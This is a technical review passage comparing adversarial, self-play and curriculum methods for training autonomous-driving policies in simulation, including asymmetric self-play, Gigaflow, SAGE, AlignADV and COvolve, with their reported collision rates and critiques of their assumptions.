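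The method's measure of realism makes this more serious. Zhang and colleagues have no formula for the true probability of a drive, so they instead use its distance from what the recorded cars did in the same scene. But the recorded drivers did not face the teacher's adversaries. Emergency braking or a sharp swerve usually takes a car away from its recorded path, so the method counts it as unrealistic even if most people would react the same way.

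The theorem relies on assumptions that trained networks may not meet. As with PAIRED, training may never reach an equilibrium. The proof assumes that the teacher can switch at once to any better policy, but gradient training may never find that policy. The networks also have a limited size and choose an action only twice a second. The student cannot copy the original teacher exactly, because the teacher knows which cars are adversaries and whom they target, and the student does not. The theorem also uses a count of crashes, while training minimises the smooth penalty.

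### How the teacher can cheat

In the theorem, a scenario is solvable if one policy can steer all the cars to safety. This is a weak requirement, because the cars can help each other. For example, an adversary might swerve into the next lane just ahead of another car. In the mixed drive, the student is driving that other car and crashes when the adversary completes the manoeuvre. In the solo drive, the teacher controls both cars and can make the adversary turn back. The teacher then gets the full reward, even though the student may have had no way to avoid the crash.

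Zhang and colleagues restrict the teacher in two ways. They split it into an adversary policy, which drives the attacking cars, and a demonstrator policy, which drives the others in the solo drive. The demonstrator has the same network design as the student and no access to the adversaries' targets, so in principle the student can learn any solution the demonstrator finds. They also replay the adversaries' accelerations and steering angles in step 3 of the training round, so the adversaries follow the same paths in both drives and cannot go easier on the demonstrator than on the student.

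Under replay, the solution is valid for one fixed set of adversary paths. If the mixed drive comes first, the adversaries respond to the student as they attack, but the demonstrator faces cars that do not respond to it. It may escape by moving into a gap that a responsive adversary would have closed. If the solo drive comes first, the student faces the unresponsive cars. It could have avoided a crash by following the demonstrator's path, but it gets no practice with drivers who brake or give way when they see a crash coming. Replay rules out solutions that depend on an adversary's help, but it makes the adversaries behave less naturally in one of the two drives. Zhang and colleagues do not extend their proof to the game with these restrictions.

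### Fewer crashes, with and without attacks

The main experiment tests the student as a controller for simulated traffic. The team trained on more than 1,000 recorded highway scenes and, separately, on Argoverse 2, a public collection of 250,000 city scenes. They then tested the highway-trained policies, without further training, on more than 100 hand-designed dangerous scenarios, such as sudden cut-ins and hard braking by the car ahead.

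All the competing methods use the same network design. Two of them imitate recorded drivers, one with an added collision penalty. A third trains further on the recordings where the imitation policy fails. Ordinary self-play uses a hand-written reward to train copies of one policy together. The adversarial method, KING, uses gradient descent to search for attacks against the current policy. It keeps a collision only if it can also find a feasible escape, which makes it a stricter competitor than a generator rewarded only for crashes.

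The table gives collision rates averaged over three training runs. The last column is the distance between the simulated and recorded final positions in the highway scenes.

| Training method | Dangerous scenarios | Highway | City | Final distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 40.4% | 1.88% | 1.02% | 5.70 m |
| Imitation with collision penalty | 26.7% | 0.37% | 0.33% | 5.83 m |
| Extra training on failed recordings | 27.8% | 4.34% | 2.02% | 6.46 m |
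| Ordinary self-play | 13.7% | 0.99% | 8.12% | 20.2 m |
| Adversarial (KING) | 12.7% | 1.42% | 1.16% | 5.80 m |
| Asymmetric self-play | 8.2% | 0.00% | 0.24% | 5.76 m |

The agent trained with asymmetric self-play crashed least in all three tests and stayed almost as close to the recordings as the one trained by imitation alone. Its lead over KING in the dangerous scenarios is 4.5 percentage points, but KING's results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2.8. The difference in ordinary highway traffic is more convincing, because adversarial training often makes ordinary driving worse and did not do so here.

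There is also some evidence that the remaining crashes were avoidable. In a separate experiment, a privileged expert that knew the other cars' true positions and plans drove through the same dangerous scenarios without a collision. So the scenarios the student failed there were probably physically solvable but beyond its ability.

### What happens without the solvability term

Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time.

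| Version | Collisions, dangerous scenarios | Collisions, highway | Final distance, highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 8.8% | 0.00% | 5.79 m |
| No solvability term | 2.1% | 1.75% | 6.75 m |
| No realism term | 18.6% | 2.33% | 8.16 m |
| Neither term | 16.4% | 2.48% | 7.12 m |
| No separate demonstrator | 12.4% | 0.07% | 6.02 m |
| No replay | 12.4% | 0.09% | 6.00 m |
| No separate demonstrator or replay | 1.3% | 0.29% | 5.90 m |

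(The full method's collision rate in dangerous scenarios is 8.8 per cent here and 8.2 per cent in the main results. The paper does not explain the difference.)

Without the solvability term, the student crashed far less often in the dangerous scenarios, at 2.1 per cent, but began to crash on ordinary highways. Zhang and colleagues describe it as overly cautious, with unnecessary and extreme evasive manoeuvres. Removing both restrictions on cheating had a similar but milder effect, which they attribute to the teacher overestimating how solvable its scenarios were. Because these experiments changed only the relevant part of the method, they give more direct evidence than CAT or SEAL that unsolvable attacks distort ordinary driving. However, the student dodged needlessly rather than driving slowly, as Mei and colleagues expect.

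A test that counted only collisions in dangerous scenarios would have ranked these overly evasive drivers first. A student that dodges at any sign of danger has not learned to distinguish an encounter where a collision is unavoidable from one with plenty of room.

Realism mattered at least as much as solvability. Without the realism term, the student did worse on every measure, and adding the solvability term back did not help in the dangerous scenarios. According to Zhang and colleagues, the teacher's scenarios were so extreme without the realism term that practice on them no longer transferred.

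Apart from its realism term, the teacher's reward stayed roughly flat during training, while the student kept improving on the dangerous scenarios. Against a frozen student, the teacher's reward rose steadily, but the teacher became a worse driver than one trained against an improving student. It could keep exploiting the same weaknesses, so it had little incentive to make its scenarios harder.

### Scenarios for a driver that the teacher has never met

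A trained teacher can also produce training scenarios for other driving systems. Zhang and colleagues used their teacher to attack the privileged expert, simulated the matching laser-scanner readings, and trained two new driving systems to prefer the expert's path to the alternatives. One system represents road users as separate objects, while the other, called object-free, predicts only which parts of the road are occupied. This tests the scenarios more than the joint training, because the new systems did not train jointly with the teacher.

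In the table, a system counts as reaching its goal only if it does so without a collision or traffic violation. The last column compares the distance each system covers on ordinary highways with the expert's.

| System | Training data | Goals reached, dangerous scenarios | Collisions, dangerous scenarios | Distance, ordinary highways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object-based | Real highway scenes | 40.2% | 58.3% | 103% |
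| Object-based | Adversarial (KING) | 83.1% | 6.2% | 104% |
| Object-based | Teacher | 92.6% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Object-free | Real highway scenes | 31.2% | 52.3% | 95% |
| Object-free | Adversarial (KING) | 38.7% | 50.9% | 97% |
| Object-free | Teacher | 64.2% | 0.0% | 62% |

The object-based system improved a great deal with almost no drawbacks. The object-free system also stopped crashing, but it missed more than a third of its goals in the dangerous scenarios and covered 35 per cent less distance on ordinary highways than after training on real scenes. None of the systems crashed on those highways, so the object-free system's caution prevented no collisions in that test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that its driving is more conservative. A version trained on the dangerous test scenarios themselves was just as slow, which suggests that the problem comes partly from the object-free system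 and not only from the teacher's scenarios. Training on solvable scenarios does not prevent over-conservative driving if the system cannot detect when caution is necessary.

In one comparison, a stationary vehicle blocks the lane. The system trained only on real data starts to slow down too late to avoid the crash, while the system trained on the teacher's scenarios brakes at once and stops in time. The second system may have learned to recognise that a safe solution will soon disappear, or it may have learned a general habit of braking early. Zhang and colleagues did not vary the distance to the stationary vehicle, so they did not test whether the system's response depends on the room left.

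### Self-play at very large scale without a teacher

Zhang and colleagues justify the teacher by arguing that ordinary self-play stops producing difficult situations. All the cars share one objective, so they learn to cooperate as they improve. Ordinary self-play did poorly in their main experiment, which fits this argument, but the training runs were small. Their own student trained on 320,000 ten-second highway scenes, or about 37 days of traffic, counting each scene once regardless of how many cars it contains.

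In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) simulated 9,500 years of driving, counting each car separately. Their simulator, Gigaflow, ran 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, and one policy controlled every road user. A full training run covered 1.6 billion km and took less than ten days on eight graphics processors. Training used no recorded human driving, no scripted scenarios and no scenario generator rewarded when the policy failed or improved.

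The resulting policy beat specialised drivers on all three benchmarks without training on any of them. It scored 94.7 in CARLA, against 88.3 for the best earlier driver. On the other two benchmarks, which use recorded traffic scenes, it scored 93.8 against 92.2 (nuPlan) and 99.2 against 94.3 (Waymax). Self-play may explain little of its advantage on nuPlan, because *CaRL* (2025), a reinforcement learning method that doesn't use self-play, reached 93.1 with a thousandth of the data. *CaRL* used a similar amount of compute in total, however, because its simulator was slower.

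The team also examined the policy's remaining collisions on Waymax, which occurred in 187 of 44,097 scenarios. In 78 of these, the policy's car was already in a collision when the scenario began, typically with a pedestrian. The team judged that the other cars' behaviour had made the crash unavoidable in another 104, and blamed the policy for only five. If these judgements are right, the policy's collision rate is close to the lowest physically possible on this benchmark. However, the team based them on recordings rather than on a privileged expert's attempts at the same scenarios.

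The best-known result, an average of 17.5 years of driving between incidents, is less informative about dangerous traffic. In that test, copies of the policy drove among themselves, all set to prioritise safety. Zhang and colleagues consider this kind of cooperative traffic too easy. The team also removed the random disturbances used in training and let the policy make decisions more often.

### What takes the teacher's place

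Cusumano-Towner and colleagues agree with much of the criticism. They write that as training progresses, ordinary situations such as driving straight between junctions dominate the data. The critic, the network that predicts the return, is accurate in these situations, so they produce almost no gradient. Liu and Feng describe the same shortage of informative samples.

Gigaflow filters single moments rather than whole scenarios. An action's advantage is how much better or worse it turned out than the critic expected. Gigaflow discards every moment whose advantage, ignoring its sign, is below 1 per cent of a running average of the largest advantages. This removes about 80 per cent of the data and more than doubles the training speed. Without the filter, the policy levelled off at a much lower score on one of the CARLA tests and failed to reach up to 5 per cent of its goals in time. The filter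 would also tend to discard the last moments before an unavoidable crash, if the critic has already predicted the crash and no action changes its severity.

Gigaflow also prevents its traffic from becoming too cooperative. Each road user receives random reward weights that the others cannot see, so some drivers have little incentive to avoid collisions and a few are willing to drive against the traffic. Up to 5 per cent sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent brake hard for no reason. These disturbances do not adapt to the policy's weaknesses, so rare combinations arise only by chance, though many do occur over a trillion simulated steps. In one test, the cars had to merge from several blocked lanes into one. They succeeded only sometimes after 10 billion steps, but reliably after 100 billion.

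*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) replicated Gigaflow on a smaller scale, training two policies on a map of Tartu in Estonia with networks about a tenth of the size. The policy that was better at avoiding collisions trained on 57 years of driving. It scored between 17 and 29 on three CARLA tests where Gigaflow scored between 92 and 99. Much of the gap came from breaking traffic rules. For example, the policy sometimes used the oncoming lane to get around the line that triggers the red-light penalty. It collided with other cars in CARLA about as rarely as Gigaflow did, but its collision rate on Waymax was 2.2 per cent, compared with Gigaflow's 0.43 per cent.

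Sisask and colleagues also conclude that their policies rely too heavily on other drivers' cooperation. When their policy tried to overtake and met an oncoming car, both cars stopped and neither resolved the situation. It also sometimes moved into an occupied lane and was hit from the side or behind. Random reward weights produced dangerous encounters but did not prevent this reliance. Late in training, 49 per cent of collisions involved a car with a very low collision penalty, although just under a fifth of all possible pairs would include such a car.

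The number of training maps matters as well as the amount of driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, a 2026 study by Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, found that in rule-based traffic, policies from pure self-play collided in 35 per cent of tests after training on 100 maps, 10 per cent after 1,000 and 8 per cent after 50,000. Adding 30 minutes of human driving to the training on 100 maps cut the rate from 35 to 22 per cent. Human data therefore helps most when maps are few, much as the realism term helped the student of Zhang and colleagues.

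Self-play traffic does become mostly uneventful, but there are other remedies besides a teacher. Gigaflow compensates with a large volume of simulation, filtering and built-in bad drivers, while asymmetric self-play uses a teacher to find the student's weaknesses directly and needs far less simulation. It is unknown which approach works better for the same amount of computation, because the two teams used different tests and neither trained its system with and without a teacher at Gigaflow's scale.

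Gigaflow also offers some evidence that a critic can recognise danger. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues placed a car at every position on a stretch of road and recorded the critic's predictions. The critic predicted low returns where the car entered a bend too fast or closed in on another vehicle at high speed. In other scenes, a speeding car lowered the predicted return without changing the policy's action. The team attributes this to the policy having no way to reduce the danger. But a low prediction can also mean that an escape exists and the current policy would miss it, and the team did not test whether the critic distinguishes this from unavoidable danger.

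## Combining solvable attacks with a curriculum: AlignADV

In asymmetric self-play, the teacher has to drive its own scenarios to show that they are solvable. AlignADV, from Mei and colleagues, instead uses a privileged expert, a hand-written driver that knows in advance where every other car will go. It retrains CAT's traffic model to propose attacks that this driver survives. Its sampler, which chooses the agent's next scenario, favours those the agent will probably fail. The team changed the generator and the sampler separately in the same experimental set-up, so their results give an estimate of what each contributes.

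### An earlier use of preference training: SAGE

AlignADV changes its traffic model through preference training, which takes pairs of paths that an opponent might follow and makes the preferred path in each pair more likely. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) had already used this technique to control how aggressive attacks are in SAGE, the system they present in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*.

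SAGE ranks paths by how threatening and realistic they are. A path that hits the agent at time step t out of T scores 10·(1 − t/T) points, so earlier collisions score higher, and a near miss scores at most 1. A path loses points for harsh acceleration, extreme turns and spinning on the spot. Any path that stays on the road ranks above any path that leaves it.

The team fine-tuned two copies of the traffic model. One gives 90 per cent of the weight to threat and 10 per cent to realism, and the other does the reverse. For levels of aggression in between, SAGE blends the parameters θ of the two networks:

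θ(λ) = (1 − λ)·θ_realistic + λ·θ_aggressive

A blend of two networks is not guaranteed to work. These two started from the same pretrained network, and Nie and colleagues found that the blends scored about as well as an average of the two networks' scores, or better. SAGE's attacks hit an agent trained only on recorded traffic in 11 per cent of scenarios at the lowest aggression setting and 28 per cent at the highest.

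SAGE gradually makes its attacks more aggressive and more frequent as it trains an agent. The table shows how the resulting agent and three others drove in recorded traffic without attacks.

| Training scenarios | Crash rate | Route completion | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 23% | 72% | 9.0 m/s |
| Rule-based attacks | 13% | 63% | 6.0 m/s |
| CAT | 18% | 67% | 7.2 m/s |
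| SAGE | 16% | 77% | 9.3 m/s |

The CAT-trained agent drove 20 per cent slower than the agent trained on recorded traffic and completed less of its route. Mei and colleagues expect unsolvable attacks to cause this over-conservative driving. SAGE's agent shows no sign of it, although SAGE never checks whether its attacks are solvable and its threat score favours early collisions, which are harder to avoid. Realistic attacks that intensify gradually may therefore be enough to prevent over-conservative driving.

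### A driver that knows the future

AlignADV trains its generator to prefer solvable attacks. As in CAT, the traffic model proposes 32 paths for the opponent in each recorded scenario. The privileged expert then drives through the scenario once for each path, following four rules.

1. It matches its speed to the faster cars around it, observes a speed limit near junctions and stops at red lights.
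2. It projects its own movement forward and checks whether its outline will overlap with that of another car.
3. If it predicts a collision from the front or side, it brakes hard. If a car is approaching fast from behind and the road ahead is clear, it accelerates.
4. It steers towards a point further along its lane.

A path counts as solvable if the expert avoids a crash and completes at least 85 per cent of its route. AlignADV pairs solvable paths with unsolvable ones from the same scenario and labels the solvable path in each pair as preferred. If the expert fails on all 32 paths, AlignADV labels the paths on which the expert got further as preferred. If the expert succeeds on all 32, AlignADV leaves the scenario out of the preference training.

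The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), comes from work on language models. For a preferred path w and a rejected path l, it minimises

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(G(w)/G₀(w)) − log(G(l)/G₀(l)) ] )

where G is the probability that the model now gives to a path, G₀ is the probability that the original model gave to it, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β is 0.05. At the start G equals G₀, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Doubling the probability of the preferred path and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss only to 0.66. Even a hundredfold change in each direction lowers it only to 0.49. With such a small β, the model can therefore move far from the original, which had learned from human driving. Mei and colleagues do not report how realistic the opponent's behaviour is after this training.

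The preference training happens once, before the agent starts to learn. The traffic model then stays fixed, and so does the set of attacks it can produce. CAT's scoring rule still adapts the choice of attack to the agent by picking the path most likely to hit it. In *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), the generator instead keeps learning from preferences throughout, in alternation with the driving agent.

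### Predicting which scenarios the agent will fail

AlignADV's sampler needs the agent's probability of success, p, in every stored scenario. Simulating them all repeatedly would be slow, so a neural network predicts p instead.

One of its inputs is a "behavioural fingerprint", a record of how the agent acts in 149 fixed traffic situations called probe states. Some are typical of recorded traffic, and others are its most dangerous moments. The agent's acceleration and steering in each probe state give 298 numbers. A small network given only these numbers predicted the average success rates of 146 saved agents with a mean error of 2.2 percentage points.

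To predict success in a particular scenario, the predictor also receives 20 moments from an earlier drive through the scenario, the actions the current agent would take at those moments, and ratings of these actions from six critics. Two critics belong to the current agent, and the other four belong to two expert agents trained beforehand. AlignADV trains the predictor on the successes and failures of saved agents, then freezes it.

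In tests, the predictor was right in 73 per cent of cases. In the tenth of cases where it was most confident of failure, the agent failed 88.5 per cent of the time. Removing the fingerprint barely changed the accuracy, from 72.9 to 72.8 per cent, and lowered the failure rate in the most confident tenth to 87.4 per cent, although Mei and colleagues call the fingerprint essential. Removing either of the two inputs based on the critics' ratings reduced accuracy to about 70 per cent, so the fingerprint evidently adds little once those ratings are available.

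Every 25,000 simulation steps, AlignADV predicts p again for the whole library, which contains the recorded scenarios and up to five attacked versions of each. It then samples scenarios with weight 1 − p. The probability of generating a new attack at the start of an episode rises from 0 to 90 per cent by the middle of training.

### Crash rates with each generator and sampler

The main experiment uses 382 training and 98 test scenarios from the Waymo data, run in the MetaDrive simulator. Mei and colleagues first compared three sources of scenarios under random sampling. Then, using the solvable attacks, they compared four samplers. The static sampler chooses scenarios by fixed measures of their complexity and risk, and the history-based sampler chooses them by the agent's past performance on them.

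| Training scenarios | Sampler | Crash rate, recorded traffic | Route completion, recorded traffic | Crash rate, under attack | Route completion, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | Random | 18.65 ± 2.70% | 73.69 ± 1.99% | 40.31 ± 1.49% | 65.77 ± 1.05% |
| CAT | Random | 15.95 ± 1.30% | 75.73 ± 1.53% | 35.77 ± 1.95% | 67.68 ± 2.39% |
| Solvable attacks | Random | 14.79 ± 2.57% | 77.84 ± 1.14% | 33.27 ± 1.34% | 70.10 ± 1.54% |
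| Solvable attacks | Static | 14.70 ± 2.32% | 74.47 ± 2.44% | 35.50 ± 4.37% | 66.21 ± 3.69% |
| Solvable attacks | History-based | 14.85 ± 1.07% | 77.13 ± 0.69% | 34.97 ± 1.85% | 69.22 ± 1.31% |
| Solvable attacks | Predicted (full AlignADV) | 11.80 ± 1.78% | 79.30 ± 1.54% | 31.37 ± 3.51% | 71.66 ± 1.93% |

The full system's crash rate was 4.2 percentage points lower than CAT's in recorded traffic and 4.4 points lower under attack. Replacing CAT's attacks with solvable ones accounts for 1.2 points of the gain in recorded traffic and 2.5 points of the gain under attack. Replacing random sampling with prediction-based sampling accounts for the other 3.0 and 1.9 points.

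The split of this improvement between the sampler and the generator is less certain than the improvement itself. Mei and colleagues trained each agent several times but do not report the number of runs. If there were five runs per agent and the spreads are standard deviations, the full system's lead over CAT in recorded traffic is about four times its standard error. The sampler's share of that lead is about twice its standard error, and the generator's share is less than one standard error. Under attack, the generator's contribution is clearer than the sampler's.

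The team did not combine CAT's original attacks with the predictive sampler, so it is unknown whether the sampler would help or do harm without the solvability training.

It is also unclear why the predictive sampler works better than the others. The static and history-based samplers did no better than random choice in recorded traffic and somewhat worse under attack, so favouring certain scenarios is not enough. Mei and colleagues attribute the difference to predictions that adjust as the agent changes. But their predictor also uses the critics of two expert agents, which the other samplers lack, and part of the gain may come from this extra information.

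### The saving in training steps

Mei and colleagues report that AlignADV needs up to 40.6 per cent fewer training steps than CAT to bring the crash rate in recorded traffic below 16 per cent. CAT took 950,002 steps, solvable attacks with random sampling took 692,842, and the full system took 564,274.

The 16 per cent crash-rate threshold favours AlignADV. CAT's final crash rate was 15.95 per cent, so it crossed the threshold only near the end of its million steps. A threshold of 17 per cent might have produced a much smaller saving, and at 15 per cent CAT would have had no result. The 36 per cent threshold for crashes under attack is similarly close to CAT's final rate of 35.77 per cent, and the saving there was 30.9 per cent. The saving in reaching 75 per cent route completion in recorded traffic was 32.1 per cent.

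The step count also leaves out the preparation. Before its own training begins, AlignADV needs the expert's test drives, a collection of saved agents with records of their drives, and two fully trained expert agents. This extra work matters less if a team can reuse it for many agents.

### Two reruns of CAT

In the rerun by Mei and colleagues, CAT reduced the crash rate under attack by 4.5 percentage points relative to training on recorded traffic, compared with 15.2 points in its original experiment. The full AlignADV agent's crash rate under attack was 31.4 per cent, higher than the 28.2 per cent originally reported for CAT, but the tests use different scenarios and possibly different attacks.

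The source of the test attacks could explain much of this gap. Mei and colleagues do not say whether the attacks came from CAT's original traffic model or from their retrained one. Nie and colleagues found that agents usually crash least under attacks from the generator they trained with. In their rerun, CAT-trained agents crashed in 30 per cent of scenarios under CAT's attacks, compared with 45 per cent for agents trained on recorded traffic. Under SAGE's attacks, the crash rates were 37 and 44 per cent. If AlignADV's test attacks came from its retrained model, the agents trained on solvable attacks had an advantage over CAT-trained agents.

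The two reruns also gave opposite results on over-conservative driving. In the SAGE experiments, training with CAT lowered route completion in recorded traffic from 72 to 67 per cent. In the AlignADV experiments, it raised route completion from 73.7 to 75.7 per cent. So in AlignADV's own comparison, the unsolvable attacks it is meant to remove did not make the agent noticeably over-conservative, though they may still have wasted training time.

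### How many attacks were unsolvable

The expert failed on 606 candidate paths before preference training and 20 afterwards, which raised the share of solvable candidates from 96.05 to 99.87 per cent. These percentages are consistent with a total of 15,360 candidates, or 32 for each of the experiment's 480 scenarios, so the test probably included scenarios that the model had trained on. It also used the same expert that had supplied the preferences. The result shows that the model learned what this expert can survive, but gives little evidence about new scenarios or other drivers.

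The candidates remained dangerous. Their minimum time to collision, which is how soon two cars would collide if neither changed course or speed, averaged 0.58 seconds both before and after training. They were also about as varied as before. Mei and colleagues describe a shift from opponents that drive into the agent's side from the next lane towards aggressive cut-ins and risky left turns.

Only 4 per cent of all CAT's candidate attacks are unsolvable, but the agent meets only the candidate that CAT selects. The 606 unsolvable paths could all belong to 19 scenarios, or every scenario could have at least one. They are probably more common among the selected attacks, because CAT's score favours early collisions, which leave less time to escape. Removing them could therefore improve training more than it would if only 4 per cent of the selected attacks were unsolvable.

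The SAGE experiments support this. Nie and colleagues aimed CAT's selected attacks at a similar rule-based expert, which crashed in 18.2 per cent of scenarios, more than four times the share of candidates that failed the AlignADV test, even though that test also counts slow drives as failures. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different scenarios, and because CAT aimed these attacks at the expert's own path, whereas in training it aims them at the agent's. SAGE's mildest attacks also coincided with crashes in 4.9 per cent of scenarios, so the aggressiveness of CAT's attacks may not explain all 18.2 per cent. Still, unsolvable attacks could well have been common enough to matter.

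The preference training may also have helped by giving the agent more practice at making progress along its route. An attack passes the test only if the expert completes 85 per cent of its route, so the generator learns to avoid attacks that block the road as well as those that force a crash. The extra practice alone could raise route completion, and the experiments do not separate its effect from that of avoiding unsolvable crashes.

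### What the expert gets wrong

The expert can pass an attack that the agent has no fair chance of surviving. For example, the expert may brake early for a car that the agent's sensors cannot detect because it is still behind a parked lorry. The agent may keep failing such an attack, and each predicted failure makes the sampler give the attack more weight.

The expert can also reject attacks that a better driver would survive. It brakes, accelerates and follows its lane, but it has no rule for swerving. If an opponent drifts in from the next lane, a driver who swerved might escape while the expert is hit. Mei and colleagues suggest replacing the expert with a group of more capable ones. This would reduce wrong rejections, but as long as the experts know the future, some attacks will still be accepted only because of that knowledge.

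The 85 per cent requirement causes a third error, which affects whether an agent can learn to recognise danger. If the only safe response is to stop and wait until the episode ends, the expert may stop correctly and still fail the test. AlignADV then counts the attack as unsolvable and makes similar ones less likely. The agent therefore gets less practice in situations where it should give up on progress, although many of these have a safe solution.

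### Why the sampler depends on the filter

Errors in the solvability test matter more because the sampler's weight, 1 − p, is highest for unsolvable scenarios. As the agent improves, the weights of the other scenarios fall, and unsolvable ones make up a growing share of its training. The table shows this for a predictor that is always right. The first column uses the shares of unsolvable attacks discussed above.

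| Unsolvable share of the library | Share of training when the agent solves 70% of the rest | Share of training when the agent solves 90% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| 4% | 12% | 29% |
| 18% | 42% | 69% |

The problem is negligible at the retrained generator's rate of 0.13 per cent. With CAT's original attacks, however, an agent that solved 90 per cent of the solvable scenarios might spend over a quarter of its training on crashes it cannot avoid. Using 1 − p instead of p(1 − p) keeps the agent practising solvable scenarios that it always fails, but this requires a generator that produces very few unsolvable ones.

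The real predictor is wrong in about a quarter of cases. If it predicts success in a scenario that the agent keeps failing, the scenario gets a low weight and seldom comes up. The predictor's inputs change with the agent, but its parameters stay frozen, so it cannot correct such mistakes. It also learned from saved agents, and the new agent may develop differently when trained on a different choice of scenarios. Mei and colleagues do not report the predictor's accuracy during the agent's training, but they propose updating the predictor continuously in future work.

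A low prediction p indicates that the agent will probably crash, but it is used only by the sampler and isn't given to the agent while it drives. The predictor also needs moments from an earlier drive through the same scenario. A low p doesn't show whether the agent lacks the necessary skill or no escape exists. Thousands of attacks had already been labelled as solvable or unsolvable using the expert's test drives, but the predictor was trained to predict only whether the agent succeeded.

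## Losing old skills while learning new ones: COvolve and dense learning

AlignADV's sampler concentrates on scenarios the agent currently fails. Any generator that does this may neglect skills the agent already has. A neural network uses the same parameters in every situation, so an update that improves its braking in a queue can also change how it merges. If merging no longer comes up in training, nothing corrects the change. Fixing one failure then brings back an older one, which the generator targets again. A replay buffer helps by repeating earlier scenarios, but it tends to drop those the agent has mastered.

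### A cycle between two policies

Suppose a generator has two scenarios. In one, the car ahead stops suddenly. In the other, the car ahead slows slightly while a lorry follows close behind. Policy A brakes hard whenever the car ahead slows, and policy B brakes gently. The table gives their success rates.

| | Sudden stop | Lorry close behind |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A (brakes hard) | 0.9 | 0 |
| Policy B (brakes gently) | 0 | 0.6 |

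An agent that drives like B always fails the sudden stop, so the generator proposes that scenario until training turns the agent into A. The lorry then hits the agent every time, so the generator switches to the lorry, and training turns the agent back into B. Each round looks like progress because success in the latest scenario rises from 0 to 0.9 or 0.6, but the agent's success rate in its worse scenario is still 0 after every round.

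Keeping both policies and choosing between them at random breaks the cycle. If the agent uses A with probability q, it succeeds in 0.9q of the sudden stops and 0.6(1 − q) of the encounters with the lorry. The lower of these two rates is highest when they are equal:

0.9q = 0.6(1 − q), so q = 0.4

Both success rates are then 0.36. Using the two policies equally would give 0.45 and 0.30, so the best mixture uses the weaker policy more often. If the generator proposes the sudden stop 40 per cent of the time, A and B also do equally well against it, and neither side can gain by changing its choice. This is a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium, in which the players choose at random with fixed probabilities.

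This protection reduces success in the sudden stop from 0.9 under policy A to 0.36. A single policy that checked the mirror before braking might achieve 0.9 in one scenario and 0.6 in the other. Mixing makes the best use of existing policies but does not produce that better one. Random choice is hard to improve on only when the agent cannot tell the scenarios apart, as in the T-shaped mazes of Beukman and colleagues.

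### Environments and policies written as code

*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) applies this calculation to a growing collection of policies and environments. Each environment is a program that produces many similar scenarios, with different traffic in each episode. The driving policy is also a program, not a neural network. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 writes both in Python.

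Each iteration has four steps.

1. The language model writes several altered versions of the best current policy. COvolve tests them in the newest environment and keeps the most successful one.
2. COvolve runs every stored policy in every stored environment, 100 times per pair, and records the success rates in a payoff table.
3. It calculates the mixture of policies whose worst success rate in any stored environment is highest.
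4. The language model writes several altered versions of the newest environment. COvolve keeps the one in which the mixture does worst.

The third step solves

p* = arg max over p, min over j, of Σᵢ pᵢ·mᵢⱼ

where mᵢⱼ is the success rate of policy i in environment j, and pᵢ is the probability of using policy i. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Filling the table takes longer, since ten policies and ten environments require 10,000 drives. With 100 drives per pair, a measured success rate of 50 per cent also has a standard error of five percentage points, so the mixture is optimal only for a noisy table.

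The prompt for a new driving environment includes the policies' code and their weights in the mixture, so the language model can look for weaknesses by reading the code as well as by trial and error. Sygkounas and colleagues let it make only one structural change at a time to a driving environment or policy, such as adding a behaviour or rewriting one component's logic.

In COvolve, a new environment has to be difficult for the whole mixture of policies, but a new policy only has to do well in the newest environment. The new policy can therefore lose an older skill, and COvolve compensates by keeping the earlier policy that still has it.

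### Urban driving in two towns

The driving experiment uses a fixed loop in Town01, a map in the CARLA simulator. The agent receives data on the car's motion, the nearest traffic light, and the positions and speeds of road users up to 35 metres ahead. It controls steering, throttle and brake. A drive succeeds if the car completes the loop and fails if it collides, runs a red light or takes too long.

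The first environments have light, orderly traffic. Later ones have denser traffic, more pedestrians crossing, cars that brake abruptly and parked cars that narrow the lane. Sygkounas and colleagues compared three ways of choosing a policy: always using the latest one, choosing among all stored policies with equal probability, and using the equilibrium mixture.

In the main run, the latest policy lost performance in earlier environments, while the mixture maintained its performance across the whole set. This result is partly guaranteed, because COvolve calculated the mixture from the policies' results in the same environments, so the mixture's worst success rate in the table can never be lower than any single policy's worst. The mixture's average success rate was also higher than the latest policy's, which the calculation did not guarantee.

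The team then tested the three strategies in Town02, a map not used in training, which has sharper turns, narrower lanes and more junctions. The table gives average scores over two complete runs of the method, with 100 test drives in each.

| Strategy | Score in Town02 |
|---|---|
| Latest policy only | 0.62 ± 0.09 |
| All policies equally | 0.13 ± 0.06 |
| COvolve's equilibrium mixture | 0.71 ± 0.05 |

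The equilibrium mixture did far better than using all policies equally, probably because many of the early policies were weak. Its lead over the latest policy is much less certain, since 0.09 is only about 1.2 times the standard error of the difference with two runs. The test also measures transfer to a new town, not memory of old environments. Sygkounas and colleagues describe the unseen test environments as substantially simpler than the training ones, and a score of 0.71 there still means that many drives failed.

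Forgetting did not appear in every task. In the main run on mazes, the latest policy was the best single policy across all the environments, and in three unseen mazes it scored a perfect 1.00, the same as the mixture. That policy was a complete path planner that computed which keys and doors it needed. A program can gain a routine for a new problem without disturbing its old ones, so the latest policy does not have to forget. A neural network does not separate its skills this way by default. COvolve's driving experiment does not include a neural network, so it gives no direct evidence that the method would stop a learned driving agent from forgetting.

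The language model consistently failed when it had to write a policy for the hardest environment directly, without the intermediate ones. GPT-4.1, an older and weaker model, produced simpler environments and policies. The mixture again outperformed the latest policy, but that comparison is based on a single run.

### Instructions against unsolvable traffic

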